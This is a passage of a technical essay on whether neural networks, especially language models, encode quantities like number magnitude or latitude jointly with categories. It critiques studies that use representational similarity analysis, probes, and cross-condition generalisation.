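where h is the height of a step at the boundary. Case E has a separate category axis like case A, but the quantity determines the category, as in case C.

The extra axis leaves every probe score the same as in case C, but it changes the distances. Two points at t = 0.3 and 0.4 are 0.1 apart in both cases. Two points at 0.45 and 0.55 are also 0.1 apart in C, but in E they are √(0.1² + h²) apart, or about 0.32 if h is 0.3.

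Case E is therefore not joint encoding in the sense used so far, because the representation contains no information about the category beyond what the quantity implies. The claim that a scale has a category boundary is about how the points are arranged, so testing it requires measuring the distances between them.

### Why learning a category might stretch the scale

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, give a theoretical reason to expect boundaries in networks that learn to classify. They consider a large, noisy layer whose activity has to identify the category of an input t, and show that the best code minimises

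½ ∫ [F_cat(t) / F_code(t)] p(t) dt,

where p(t) is how common each input is. F_code measures how much the layer's activity changes, relative to its noise, when t changes slightly. F_cat measures how much the probabilities of the categories change. Since F_cat is on top, a network that can't be sensitive everywhere should be most sensitive where F_cat is large, which is near the boundary.

For two categories, F_cat = P′(t)² / [P(t)(1 − P(t))], where P(t) is the probability of the second category. In one of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's examples, the categories are Gaussians centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. F_cat is 4 at the boundary, 1.7 at the centre of either category and 0.3 at t = 1. It is highest at the boundary because an error in t matters most where it could change the category chosen. An ideal observer can distinguish t from t + δ with a sensitivity of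 δ√F_code, so greater F_code at the boundary makes nearby values easier to tell apart there, as psychologists find with listeners.

Their simulations are consistent with this. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it a series of images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. Before training, the distance between the activations for neighbouring images was roughly constant along the series. After training, the distance peaked where the network's answer changed. In a similar network with three hidden layers, the peak was higher in deeper layers.

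In a series of images that turned dogs into cats, distances in the early layers were largest where a tongue appeared in the picture, because the images themselves differed most there. These layers had no peak at the boundary between the species. A jump in a representation can therefore come from a jump in the input, even if the network has not learned a category.

### Comparing matrices of distances

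The usual way to test for extra distance at a boundary is representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as characterising a representation by the distances between its responses to a set of inputs. It takes four steps:

1. Run each input through the network and save its activations at the chosen layer.
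2. Compute the distance between every pair of activation vectors. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Write down the distances that each hypothesis predicts for the same pairs.
4. Correlate the measured distances with the predicted ones, usually by rank (Spearman's ρ), so that only the order of the distances matters.

This method doesn't require fitting a probe, which helps when there are thousands of activations and few inputs. But it weights each direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it, so a small component may barely affect the result even if a probe could read it.

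Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this to numbers written in digits, with the change from one digit to two, or from two to three, as the category boundary. Let bᵢⱼ be 1 if the numbers xᵢ and xⱼ lie on opposite sides of the boundary and 0 otherwise. His main hypotheses were:

- Continuous: |log xᵢ − log xⱼ|
- Additive: |log xᵢ − log xⱼ| + λbᵢⱼ
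- Multiplicative: |log xᵢ − log xⱼ| · (1 + γbᵢⱼ)
- Category only: bᵢⱼ

On a log scale, 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20. Cacioli had tested this scale in a companion paper, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026). For numbers between 1 and 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, log distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the measured distances at the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for ordinary differences. He notes that any smooth compression would give similar correlations.

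### Digit counts in six language models

Cacioli tested six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. He placed each number from 4 to 20 in four sentences, such as "Approximately 14 cases were observed", averaged the activations over the sentences and computed cosine distances. He repeated this for 13 numbers from 70 to 130. For comparison, he tested false boundaries at 15 (among the numbers 11 to 19) and at 150 (among numbers from 130 to 170).

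The additive hypothesis fitted better than the continuous one in every model, at both boundaries and at each of the 15 to 23 layers he had designated as primary. The table gives the gain in rank correlation, averaged over those layers. The column for nonsense words is a control discussed below. "Unique variance" is the share of variance that bᵢⱼ explains when added to a separate regression of the measured distances on log distance.

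| Model | Gain in ρ at 10 | Gain in ρ at 100 | Gain in ρ, ordered nonsense words | Unique variance at 10 | Extra token at the boundary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.012 | 5.0% | No |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.004 | 6.7% | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.017 | 7.9% | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 14.5% | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.004 | 17.4% | Yes |
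| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.007 | 26.7% | Yes |

The gains in ρ are hard to interpret because Cacioli fixed λ at 1 instead of fitting it. The largest log distance within a category is 0.81 (between 4 and 9), so the additive hypothesis puts 9 and 10 further apart than any two numbers on the same side of the boundary. Since ρ depends only on the order of the distances, the hypothesis in effect sorts pairs first by whether they cross the boundary and then by log distance. A perfectly continuous code would fit that order badly, so the gain doesn't come merely from adding a term, but a code with a small, real step at the boundary could also fit it badly.

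The gains at 100 are 4 to 14 times as large as those at 10, but this doesn't mean that the step is that much higher, because there is much more room for improvement at 100. The numbers from 70 to 130 differ by less than a factor of two, and log distance alone explains their arrangement poorly. Its best correlation is between 0.14 and 0.44 depending on the model, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 at 10. Even with the boundary term, the best correlations at 100 are only 0.32 to 0.68.

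The sizes of individual steps provide the most direct evidence. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average distance between other neighbours. The same ratio at 15 was 0.92 to 1.07. A purely logarithmic scale would give 1.05 at 10 and 1.01 at 15. This measure depends little on the choice of curve for the rest of the scale.

### Could the boundary be an artefact?

The boundary term doesn't seem to be correcting for the logarithm being the wrong curve. It could be, because pairs that cross the boundary also tend to be further apart. Over the 136 pairs of numbers from 4 to 20, bᵢⱼ has a correlation of 0.71 with log distance. But if there were no boundary and the true distances were ordinary differences, differences between reciprocals, or squared log distances, the boundary term would add less than 0.5% of variance in each case, with a negative sign. Only a curve that is unusually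 steep near 10 would produce 5 to 27%, and such a curve is hard to distinguish from a category boundary with a soft edge.

Adding a step at the false boundary of 15 made the fit worse in every model, so a step doesn't automatically improve the fit. However, because λ was fixed at 1, this result rules out only a large step at 15. The regression would be a fairer comparison because it fits the size of the step, but Cacioli reports it only for real boundaries.

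At 150 the gain was small but positive in all six models, between 0.012 and 0.042. Cacioli suspects leakage from the boundary at 100, but every number tested around 150 is above 100, so no pair crosses that boundary. The cut at 150 also falls where the tens digit changes, which makes it a less neutral control than 15.

Another control replaced the numbers with 17 nonsense words, such as "blicket". Adding a boundary in the middle improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017 when the text gave the words an order, and made almost no difference or worsened the fit when it didn't. Cacioli interprets the gain as a trace of categorical structure that real numerals amplify. But nothing in the list marks a boundary, so the method may also produce gains of this size by accident, and Llama's gain of 0.023 at 10 is not far above its 0.012 for the nonsense words. The comparison is also uneven because the predicted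 distances for the words were differences in position, up to 16. If λ was still 1, crossing the boundary counted for no more than one extra place in the list, so even a large step in the representation could have produced only a small gain.

Cacioli also tested whether a verbal category is enough to create a boundary, using temperatures from −20 to 100°C with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. Adding the boundary worsened the fit in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069. He takes this as evidence that knowing the words "hot" and "cold" doesn't create a boundary. But in four of the models, the cut at 22°C worsened the fit less than a control cut at 43°C (0.009 versus 0.063 in Qwen). The two tests used different ranges, so this is only a hint of a boundary, but the temperature results don't clearly rule one out. Cacioli also acknowledges that people disagree about where hot begins.

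The small number of inputs makes the significance tests weak. The F-test for the boundary term assumes that the 136 distances are independent, but they are far from it because they come from only 17 numbers. Finding the effect in all 17 layers does not amount to 17 replications, because each layer adds to what earlier layers produced. Cacioli's Mantel test, a permutation test, shuffles the numbers and recomputes the correlation. It shows that the additive hypothesis fits better than chance, but not that it fits better than the continuous one.

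Mantel tests also give too many false positives when neighbours resemble each other, as neighbouring numbers do. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) simulated unrelated variables that each varied smoothly over a map. For the smoothest variables, tests that should have had a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 25 to 40%, and controlling for distance on the map didn't fix this. A more convincing test would fit a step at each of the 16 possible places between 4 and 20 and check whether the step at 10 fits clearly better than the others. The agreement between model families is better evidence than any of the p-values.

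### Spelling and tokens

Numbers change from one digit to two at the boundary of 10, and none of the controls separates the effect of this change in spelling from that of the category. Edit distance is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. It is 1 for nearly all pairs on the same side of the boundary (4 and 9, or 12 and 17) and 2 for nearly all pairs that cross it (4 and 17). Using an edit distance of 2 to identify pairs that cross the boundary classifies 121 of the 136 pairs correctly.

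Language models are sensitive to the edit distance between numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A measure based on log distance explained 61% of the variance in the ratings on average, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Every number in that range was a single token in these models, so the effect of edit distance doesn't depend on numbers being split into several tokens.

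Cacioli's results also suggest that the effect doesn't require numbers to be split into several tokens. Llama 3 uses one token for each of these numbers, while the other models use an extra token at each boundary. At 10, the two Llama models have the smallest gains, so he concludes that the extra token amplifies the effect. At 100, though, they have the second and third largest gains.

He accepts that the format of the numerals causes the boundary and calls it "structural" categorical perception, as opposed to the kind that comes from learning a category. This is a reasonable description of the geometry, but it makes the boundary similar to the tongue in the dog pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory concerns networks trained to classify, and nobody trained these models specifically to sort numbers by length. Testing an untrained copy of each model would help, because a step that is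 already there would come from the input.

The models' answers give little sign that they can use the boundary as a category. When Cacioli asked them whether a number had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen switched answers near 10. Phi, which had the largest boundary term, never switched. In five of the six models, the two possible answers to "which is larger?" differed more in score when the pair crossed the boundary.

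Cacioli also intervened in Llama 3 8B Instruct by fitting a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest and adding it to the activations. He then measured the change in that score difference, which was normally about 8. At layer 5 the change was 0.62, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the boundary is easier to see in the distances, it was 0.018. He concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that do the comparison. However, he scaled the added vector by the size of the probe's weights, which tend to shrink as activations grow in later layers, so some of the decline may come from weaker interventions. The direction also can't distinguish category from size. Group membership explains 74% of the variance in the logarithms of these 17 numbers (η² = 0.74), so a direction that separates one-digit numbers from longer ones will also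 separate small numbers from large ones.

### Digits inside a number's representation

Numerals contain finer categories than length, since each digit takes one of ten values. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* reports that probes reading each digit from a circle recovered all the digits of unseen numbers below about 2,000 with 91% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that read the whole value from a single circle were right less than 1% of the time, and accuracy in most other bases was 20% or lower. Llama has a separate token for every number up to 999, so its digit representations aren't copied directly from its tokens.

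The circles also have some effect on the output. When the researchers moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it, Llama produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit along a linear scale for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found related patterns in numbers taken from ordinary sentences. Their probes, built on the assumption that activations rise and fall in waves as the number increases, identified unseen numbers with over 90% accuracy at most layers of six models.

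A wave pattern alone is weak evidence of digit categories, though. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, the vector with which the network begins processing it. For N consecutive numbers, the strength of the pattern that repeats every T numbers depends on

F = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πin/T).

For T = 10, a large F means that the average embedding differs between numbers with different last digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They found the same periods in how often numbers occur in text, with no network involved.

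Fu and colleagues prove that such patterns are necessary for a linear probe to read the last digit, but not sufficient. The average embedding can differ between digits while the individual embeddings overlap too much to classify. In their experiments, a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, learned from the same text. The LSTM had a stronger pattern of period 10, but probes read the last digit from it no better than chance. Probes on the transformer scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The periods depend on the notation. Networks trained on addition in base 15 instead developed categories with periods 3, 5 and 15 that probes could read.

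A model's errors can also hint that it represents digits separately. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models long rows of identical symbols to count, so the items contained no digits. Past the length at which Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash began to miscount, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit of its answers stayed correct throughout the range tested. This is weak evidence about the representation, because the model reasons in text before it answers and may have dropped the hundred in that text.

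Periodic components are compatible with a continuous scale. Suppose a number's representation is

(a·log n, b·cos(2πn/10), b·sin(2πn/10)),

which is a spiral that advances with size and turns once every ten numbers. Size can be read along the first axis and the last digit from the other two. The squared distance between m and n is

a²(log m − log n)² + 4b² sin²(π(m − n)/10).

If a is large compared with b, comparing distances will mostly reveal the logarithm, even though the last digit can be read exactly. Cacioli reports in his companion paper that log magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the variation in distances between numbers, while digit count explained 8 to 15%. He planned to look for periodic components only if the smooth curves fitted badly, so he never ran that test. It would have been difficult anyway, because nearly all his numbers above 10 were multiples of 10. So the same representation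 can encode a number's approximate size continuously and its digits as categories.

The last digit's circle can't explain the step at 10, because the position on the circle changes by the same amount from 9 to 10 as from 14 to 15. A code for the tens digit could explain it, since that digit first appears at 10. But such a code would also produce steps from 19 to 20 and from 29 to 30, where the number of digits stays the same. Checking for a step at 20 or 30 would therefore show whether the boundary at 10 comes from the number's length or its tens digit.

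## Does one readout of the quantity work in every category?

People write the same number as 570 or 5.7 × 10². A language model might place both notations on one scale of magnitude or have a separate scale for each. A network might have one direction for latitude that works in every country, or a different direction in each. The representation is separable only if the categories share one scale. A probe trained on all the categories together can score well even when they don't, because it can combine several scales into one readout.

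### How a probe combines two scales

Toy cases A and D differ in this way. The representation is (t, c, 0) in A, while in D it is (t, 0, 0) when c = 0 and (0, t, 1) when c = 1. Suppose a ridge regression with a very small penalty predicts t as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

If we train it on both categories of A, its predictions are w₁t + b for c = 0 and w₁t + w₂ + b for c = 1. Both equal t only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = b = 0. The third activation is always zero, so the penalty sets w₃ to zero.

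The readout predicts w₁t + b in one category of D and w₂t + w₃ + b in the other. Both predictions equal t for every t only if w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ = b = 0. The resulting weights, (1, 1, 0), are the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the separate directions that encode t in the two categories.

If we train on c = 0 alone, the inputs are (t, 0, 0) in both cases. These inputs don't constrain w₂ or w₃, so the penalty sets both to zero.

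| Trained on | Weights in A | R² on c = 1 in A | Weights in D | R² on c = 1 in D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both categories | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| c = 0 only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −3 |

The weights (1, 1, 0) would also have fitted the c = 0 inputs of D perfectly. So a failed transfer shows only that data from one category don't determine what the readout should be in the other. A single readout may still work in both categories.

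A pooled probe can combine far more than two scales. Suppose the representation in category k is αₖ + βₖt, where αₖ is an offset and βₖ is the direction in which the representation moves as t increases. To read t perfectly, a probe with weights w and bias b needs w·βₖ = 1 and w·αₖ + b = 0 for every category. With n activations, there are n + 1 unknowns and two equations per category, so a solution almost always exists for up to (n + 1)/2 categories. With the 4,096 activations of Llama-2-7B, a pooled probe could read latitude even if every country had its own scale for it.

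Noise in real activations makes this kind of readout worse. If each activation has independent noise of variance s², the readout has noise of variance s²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is 1 in A, 2 in D, and K when there are K perpendicular scales. If a pooled probe does clearly worse than probes fitted within single categories, that is a hint of separate scales, especially since the pooled probe has more training data.

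### Training on one category or on many

Scales can also overlap partly. Suppose each category's direction mixes a shared component with one of its own, so that the cosine of the angle between any two directions is ρ. If we ignore noise and offsets, a probe trained on K categories will respond to the quantity in a new category with a slope of

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the slope is 0.3 after training on one category, 0.81 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred, because the category-specific components average out and leave the shared one. Training on one category and testing on another can therefore make the scales look nearly unrelated, while leaving out one category at a time, as in the test on held-out countries, suggests a common scale. Both results are correct, because the pairwise test measures how similar two scales are, while the leave-one-out test measures whether the scales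 have enough in common for a probe to find, which is possible without full separability (ρ = 1).

### Wrong direction or wrong offset

A low R² in a new category can have several causes. Let r be the correlation between predicted and true values in that category, q the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, δ the average error and σ the standard deviation of the true values. Then

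R² = r² − (q − r)² − (δ/σ)².

If the probe's direction is unrelated to the quantity in the new category, r is near zero. If the direction is right but the category shifts every prediction by the same amount, r stays high and only the last term gets worse.

A variant of A shows how much a shift can lower R². Let the representation be (t + c/2, c, 0), so that the category moves points along the quantity's own axis. A probe trained on c = 0 has weights (1, 0, 0) and predicts t + 0.5 for c = 1. The predictions rank these inputs perfectly, but δ is 0.5 and σ² is 1/12, so R² is 1 − 3 = −2, almost as bad as the −3 in D. If we subtract the average error from the predictions, R² rises to 1 in the shifted case but only to 0 in D, where the probe predicts the same value for every input.

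The shifted case is still separable because changing t moves the representation the same way in both categories. A pooled probe recovers t exactly with weights (1, −½, 0), using the category axis to cancel the shift. An offset failure alone is therefore poor evidence that the categories use separate scales.

To find out which kind of failure has occurred, we can train a probe without the new category, apply it there, and regress its predictions on the true values to get a slope and an offset for that category. A pooled probe doesn't help with this comparison, because in D its slope is 1 and its offset is 0 in both categories. We can also reasonably refit the slope and offset on a few labelled inputs from the new category. Refitting can reverse the order of the readout's predictions, but it can't create an order that the readout lacks, and the R² after refitting is r².

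### Comparing the directions themselves

Another test compares the directions βₖ without making any predictions. Within each category k, we regress each activation on the quantity, and the slopes together form βₖ. The cosine between β₀ and β₁ is 1 in A and in the shifted case, and 0 in D.

βₖ is a better guide to separability than probe weights, which many researchers compare instead. A good probe also gives less weight to noisy directions, so its weights needn't point the same way as βₖ. Two categories with the same βₖ but different noise will have different probe weights.

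Either cosine needs a baseline. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares probes for different attributes across the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. It treats a cosine as meaningful if it lies outside the range that contains 99.9% of cosines between random vectors. For vectors with about 8,200 components, that range is only about ±0.04. This baseline is too lenient, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and two unrelated probes fitted to them can be more alike than two random vectors.

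Shuffling the real data avoids this problem, and we can do it in two ways. If we shuffle the quantity within each category and refit, we get the range of cosines to expect from unrelated directions. If we subtract each category's means from the activations and the quantity, then shuffle the category labels and refit, we get the range to expect when all categories share one direction. A measured cosine above the first range and below the second suggests that the categories' scales overlap only partly.

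The second comparison matters because estimation error lowers cosines even when the scale is the same. Suppose we fit a direction on each of two halves of the Norwegian cities and the cosine between them is 0.3, and the same happens for Chile. A cosine of 0.24 between Norway and Chile then looks low, but dividing it by √(0.3 × 0.3) gives an estimate of 0.8 for the true directions. (This assumes independent errors and equal numbers of cities in every fit.)

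### Cross-condition generalisation in the brain

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) developed the standard neuroscience versions of both tests, for variables with two values, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They trained two monkeys to respond to four images by either releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning, which put the monkey in a different "context". Each trial's context, reward and correct action placed it in one of eight conditions. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex.

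An ordinary decoder for context is trained on some trials from all eight conditions and tested on other trials from the same eight. To measure cross-condition generalisation performance, Bernardi and colleagues trained the decoder on three of the four conditions in each context and tested it on the remaining two conditions, one from each context. They averaged the accuracy over every choice of training conditions.

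Two neural codes can have similar ordinary decoding accuracy but differ greatly in cross-condition generalisation. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the second after an image appeared, ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the neurons responded to the image, ordinary decoding was also about 90% accurate, but cross-condition generalisation was about 80%.

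Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary decoders could recover nearly all of these groupings, including many with no meaning in the task, but few of the decoders generalised. If the conditions sit at random places in a space with many neurons, a linear decoder can separate almost any grouping, much as a pooled regression can combine almost any set of scales.

For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues used a random geometric model as well as shuffled labels. The model moves each condition's cloud of responses to a random place while keeping the overall spread. This preserves information about every condition but removes any systematic relation between them. Beating the model is therefore evidence of a shared arrangement, whereas beating shuffled labels shows only that the responses contain some information.

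Their second measure, the parallelism score, compares directions. To compute it for context, they paired each condition in one context with a condition in the other and took the unit vector from one to the other:

vᵢ = (fᵢ − gᵢ) / ‖fᵢ − gᵢ‖,

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the average responses to the two conditions. Four pairs give four vectors, and the score is the average cosine over the six ways of choosing two of them. Since the right pairing isn't obvious, they tried all 24 and kept the highest score. Keeping the highest score inflates it, so the shuffled data have to go through the same procedure. A continuous quantity doesn't need this search. The equivalent score is the average cosine between the directions βₖ over all pairs of categories.

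Bernardi and colleagues point out that a decoder may fail to generalise even when the directions are parallel. The test conditions may lie closer together than the training conditions, the noise may tilt the decoder, or the other variable may shift points along the direction being read. The shifted version of A has this last problem. If we train a decoder on c = 0 to tell whether t exceeds 0.5, it will classify every input with c = 1 as above 0.5 and score 50%, although the parallelism score is 1. An offset alone can therefore produce a chance result. The two measures mostly agreed in the monkeys' recordings, so offsets probably don't explain most of the failures. Scoring the decoder by AUC would remove the ambiguity, because AUC depends only on the order of the decoder's outputs.

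When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for context was lower by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not significant, but its error bars were about three times as wide. In the prefrontal areas the two measures fell by nearly the same amount, so the contrast between them there mostly reflects how precisely each was measured. This makes the result weak evidence that behaviour depends on the geometry rather than on the amount of information.

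One variable can have a shared readout when the other does not. In D, with t limited to 0 and 1, a classifier that separates the categories at t = 0 uses the third activation, which also works at t = 1. A classifier trained at t = 1 has weights (−1, 1, 1) and a threshold of ½, and it also works at t = 0. The category readout therefore transfers perfectly in both directions, even though the quantity readout does not transfer between categories. This means that testing whether country can be read at every latitude cannot replace testing whether latitude can be read in every country.

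A shared readout may also develop with practice. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, one set of stimuli signalled the context with blue or green and another with pink or khaki. Early in learning, neurons' context preferences in the two sets were not significantly correlated (r = −0.15). By the end of learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

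Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to language models on a text version of the monkeys' task. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised the parallelism score by about 33% and cross-condition generalisation by about 13%. When they trained the higher layers directly towards this geometry, the models inferred a change of rules from a single error 2.7 times as often. But these variables are all discrete, so a decoder only has to put each point on the correct side of a boundary, whereas a readout of latitude also needs the right slope.

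### Different kinds of places and works

Gurnee and Tegmark considered whether their latitude probe was the sum of one direction for cities and another for natural landmarks, which is case D. To test this, they left one type of entity, such as books or films, out of the training data at a time, but only if that type made up a minority of its dataset. The table gives the proximity error for each omitted type (random predictions score 0.5).

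| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, ordinary → held out | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.120 → 0.151 | 0.117 → 0.147 | 0.113 → 0.147 |
| US places | 0.206 → 0.262 | 0.197 → 0.259 | 0.173 → 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.313 → 0.367 | 0.310 → 0.377 | 0.266 → 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 → 0.168 | 0.153 → 0.159 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.224 → 0.305 | 0.207 → 0.283 | 0.159 → 0.271 |
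| News headlines | 0.199 → 0.289 | 0.171 → 0.266 | 0.144 → 0.219 |

For world places, leaving out a type of entity raised the error by 26 to 30%, while leaving out a country more than doubled it. If cities and landmarks had perpendicular scales, the error would have been much larger. The first few principal components also separated the types of entity, so the representation seems to encode type as well as location, much as in A.

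However, a representation that encoded only each place's country would also pass this test. A Norwegian lake and a Norwegian city would share a country feature, so a probe trained on cities would place the lake in Norway. The test shows that the readout works across types of place, but not that it can locate a place more precisely than its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark name songs, films and books as the main exception. The rank correlation there stayed high, and they suspect the probe had the wrong offset because the types aren't evenly distributed over time. That would be the same kind of failure as in the shifted case. But headlines did about as badly, and in the two smaller models their error rose more than the error for songs, films and books. A wrong offset may or may not explain the result for headlines.

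### Two notations for the same number

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) give the clearest language-model example of a pooled probe outperforming probes trained on one category and tested on another. They asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and trained ridge regressions to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activations at its last token. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998 on new numbers.

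A probe could get part of that score from the number of digits alone. The dataset has equally many pairs of each length from two to nine digits, and if the numbers are evenly spread within each length, digit count explains almost 99% of the variance in the logarithm. The pooled probe explains more than 80% of the remaining variance, so it also distinguishes sizes among numbers of the same length.

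Probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other. The R² was 0.56 when probes trained on ordinary decimals were tested on scientific notation, and 0.34 in the opposite direction. Yuchi and colleagues call these probes underdetermined because each was trained on only one kind of data. This is the same problem as the unconstrained weights in D.

These numbers don't fit the extreme version of D, though. The squared correlation can't be lower than R², so the correlations must be at least 0.75 and 0.58. Perpendicular scales would give correlations close to zero. The two notations therefore seem to share part of a scale. It's unclear how much of the loss comes from an offset, since Yuchi and colleagues don't report slopes or offsets for the transfers. They also equate R² with the squared correlation, which is correct for a regression on its own training data but not for a transferred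 probe. If they computed the transfer scores that way, the correlations are exactly 0.75 and 0.58, and an offset wouldn't have affected the scores.

The difference between 0.56 and 0.34 is also hard to interpret. Each probe used its own best layer, and the best layers for scientific notation were near the top of the network, so the two transfers may involve different layers. A probe trained on scientific notation could also rely on the exponent, which is the number's last token and which decimals lack. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for emotions. In every model tested, probes trained on clinical vignettes without emotional keywords transferred better to texts with keywords than keyword-trained probes did to the vignettes, apparently because the keyword-trained probes had come to depend on the keywords. Uneven transfer can thus come from a cue present in only one category,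 even if both categories share a scale.

The models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, but the seven open models were right only 50 to 70% of the time when the notations differed. A separate scale for each notation would explain this if later layers combine the scales poorly. Yuchi and colleagues suggest instead that the size of a number in scientific notation becomes readable too late in the network for the model to use it.

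On numbers from scientific papers, a single probe reached an R² of only 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may lie in different subspaces. If so, role would be a category, and each role would have its own scale. One could check this by training a probe on numbers in one role and testing it on numbers in another.

Individual neurons also give some evidence of a shared scale. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) identified neurons that respond most strongly to a particular range of numbers and compared their responses to digits ("17") and words ("seventeen"). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the two response curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70. Randomly chosen neurons reached 0.30 to 0.51, so about half or more of that correlation appears even without selecting neurons for their response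 to numbers. The margin over random neurons was large in Phi and modest in one of the Mistral models. The effect was weaker in Qwen. Correlation also ignores differences in the height and strength of the two curves, so a neuron could pass this test and still give a readout the wrong slope or offset.

### Position and size across object classes

Vision is a better setting for this test than geography because researchers can vary the quantity independently of the category. Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo did this in 2016 with 64 objects from eight categories, including animals, boats, chairs and faces. They gave each object a random position, size and pose and put it on an unrelated background, so a representation that encoded only category would not appear to encode position.

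They recorded from V4, an intermediate stage of the monkey visual system, and from the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage that is important for recognising objects. Linear readouts of category were better in the later area, as expected, but so were readouts of position, size and pose. This was surprising because one might expect a system that recognises a chair anywhere to discard the chair's position. Slides from a Stanford course show the same pattern in an artificial network, where training on categorisation improved estimates of an object's horizontal position.

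These results show that one population of neurons can carry both kinds of variable, but a readout trained on all eight categories could improve whether the categories share one position scale or each have their own. Fitting eight separate scales requires satisfying only 16 equations, two per category, and the recordings had more than a hundred sites, which gives the readout enough weights to do so. Training the position readout without one category, such as faces, and then testing it on that category would distinguish the two possibilities.

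Tiberi and Sompolinsky, in *Manifold geometry underlies a unified code for category and category-independent features*, show that convolutional networks, a common type of vision network, can develop a joint code of this kind. Their theory treats the responses to all images of one category as a manifold, and they use it to identify which properties of these manifolds allow an accurate readout of variables such as position and size. A network can improve those properties while preserving the ones that support classification.

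They also find that recording only some of the units, or using only a few categories, affects estimates of how well a regression can perform. The equations for a pooled readout suggest that this is partly because a probe has enough free weights to combine separate scales when there are few categories, but needs a common scale when there are many. With the same number of units, a high score over hundreds of object classes is therefore better evidence of a shared scale than the same score over eight.

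Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, offer a measure of how efficiently a population encodes a quantity. They divide the quantity into P bins, such as five ranges of size, and treat the responses within each bin as a manifold. A readout w is acceptable if

|w·x − yₘ| ≤ ε

for every response x in every bin m, where yₘ is the bin's value and ε is the largest error allowed. They then project the responses at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions in which an acceptable readout still exists at least half the time. The regression capacity is P/N_crit. If five bins need ten dimensions, the capacity is 0.5.

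A higher capacity means another neuron could read the quantity to the required accuracy from fewer inputs. In the theory's simplest models, capacity falls when the manifolds are larger or have more dimensions, because the readout must then be insensitive to more irrelevant variation. Slatton and colleagues applied the measure to monkey recordings, using five bins of 15 images each. Capacity for size and for horizontal and vertical position was higher in V4 than in the raw pixels, and higher still in the inferior temporal cortex, consistent with the earlier decoding results.

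They estimated capacity separately for each broad class of object, such as animals or fruit, and then averaged. This misses the difference between A and D. With no tolerance for error, the critical dimension in both A and D is 1 for c = 0 and 2 for c = 1. If we put both categories into the same bins, it is 2 in A and 3 in D, because D needs an extra dimension for its second scale.

Slatton and colleagues estimated regression capacity separately for each class because very different objects are unlikely to share a meaningful absolute angle of rotation. There is no obvious way to say that a pear and a horse face the same direction. Their positions on the screen can be compared, since the left edge is in the same place for both. Pooling the classes for position would make regression capacity sensitive to whether the classes share a scale.

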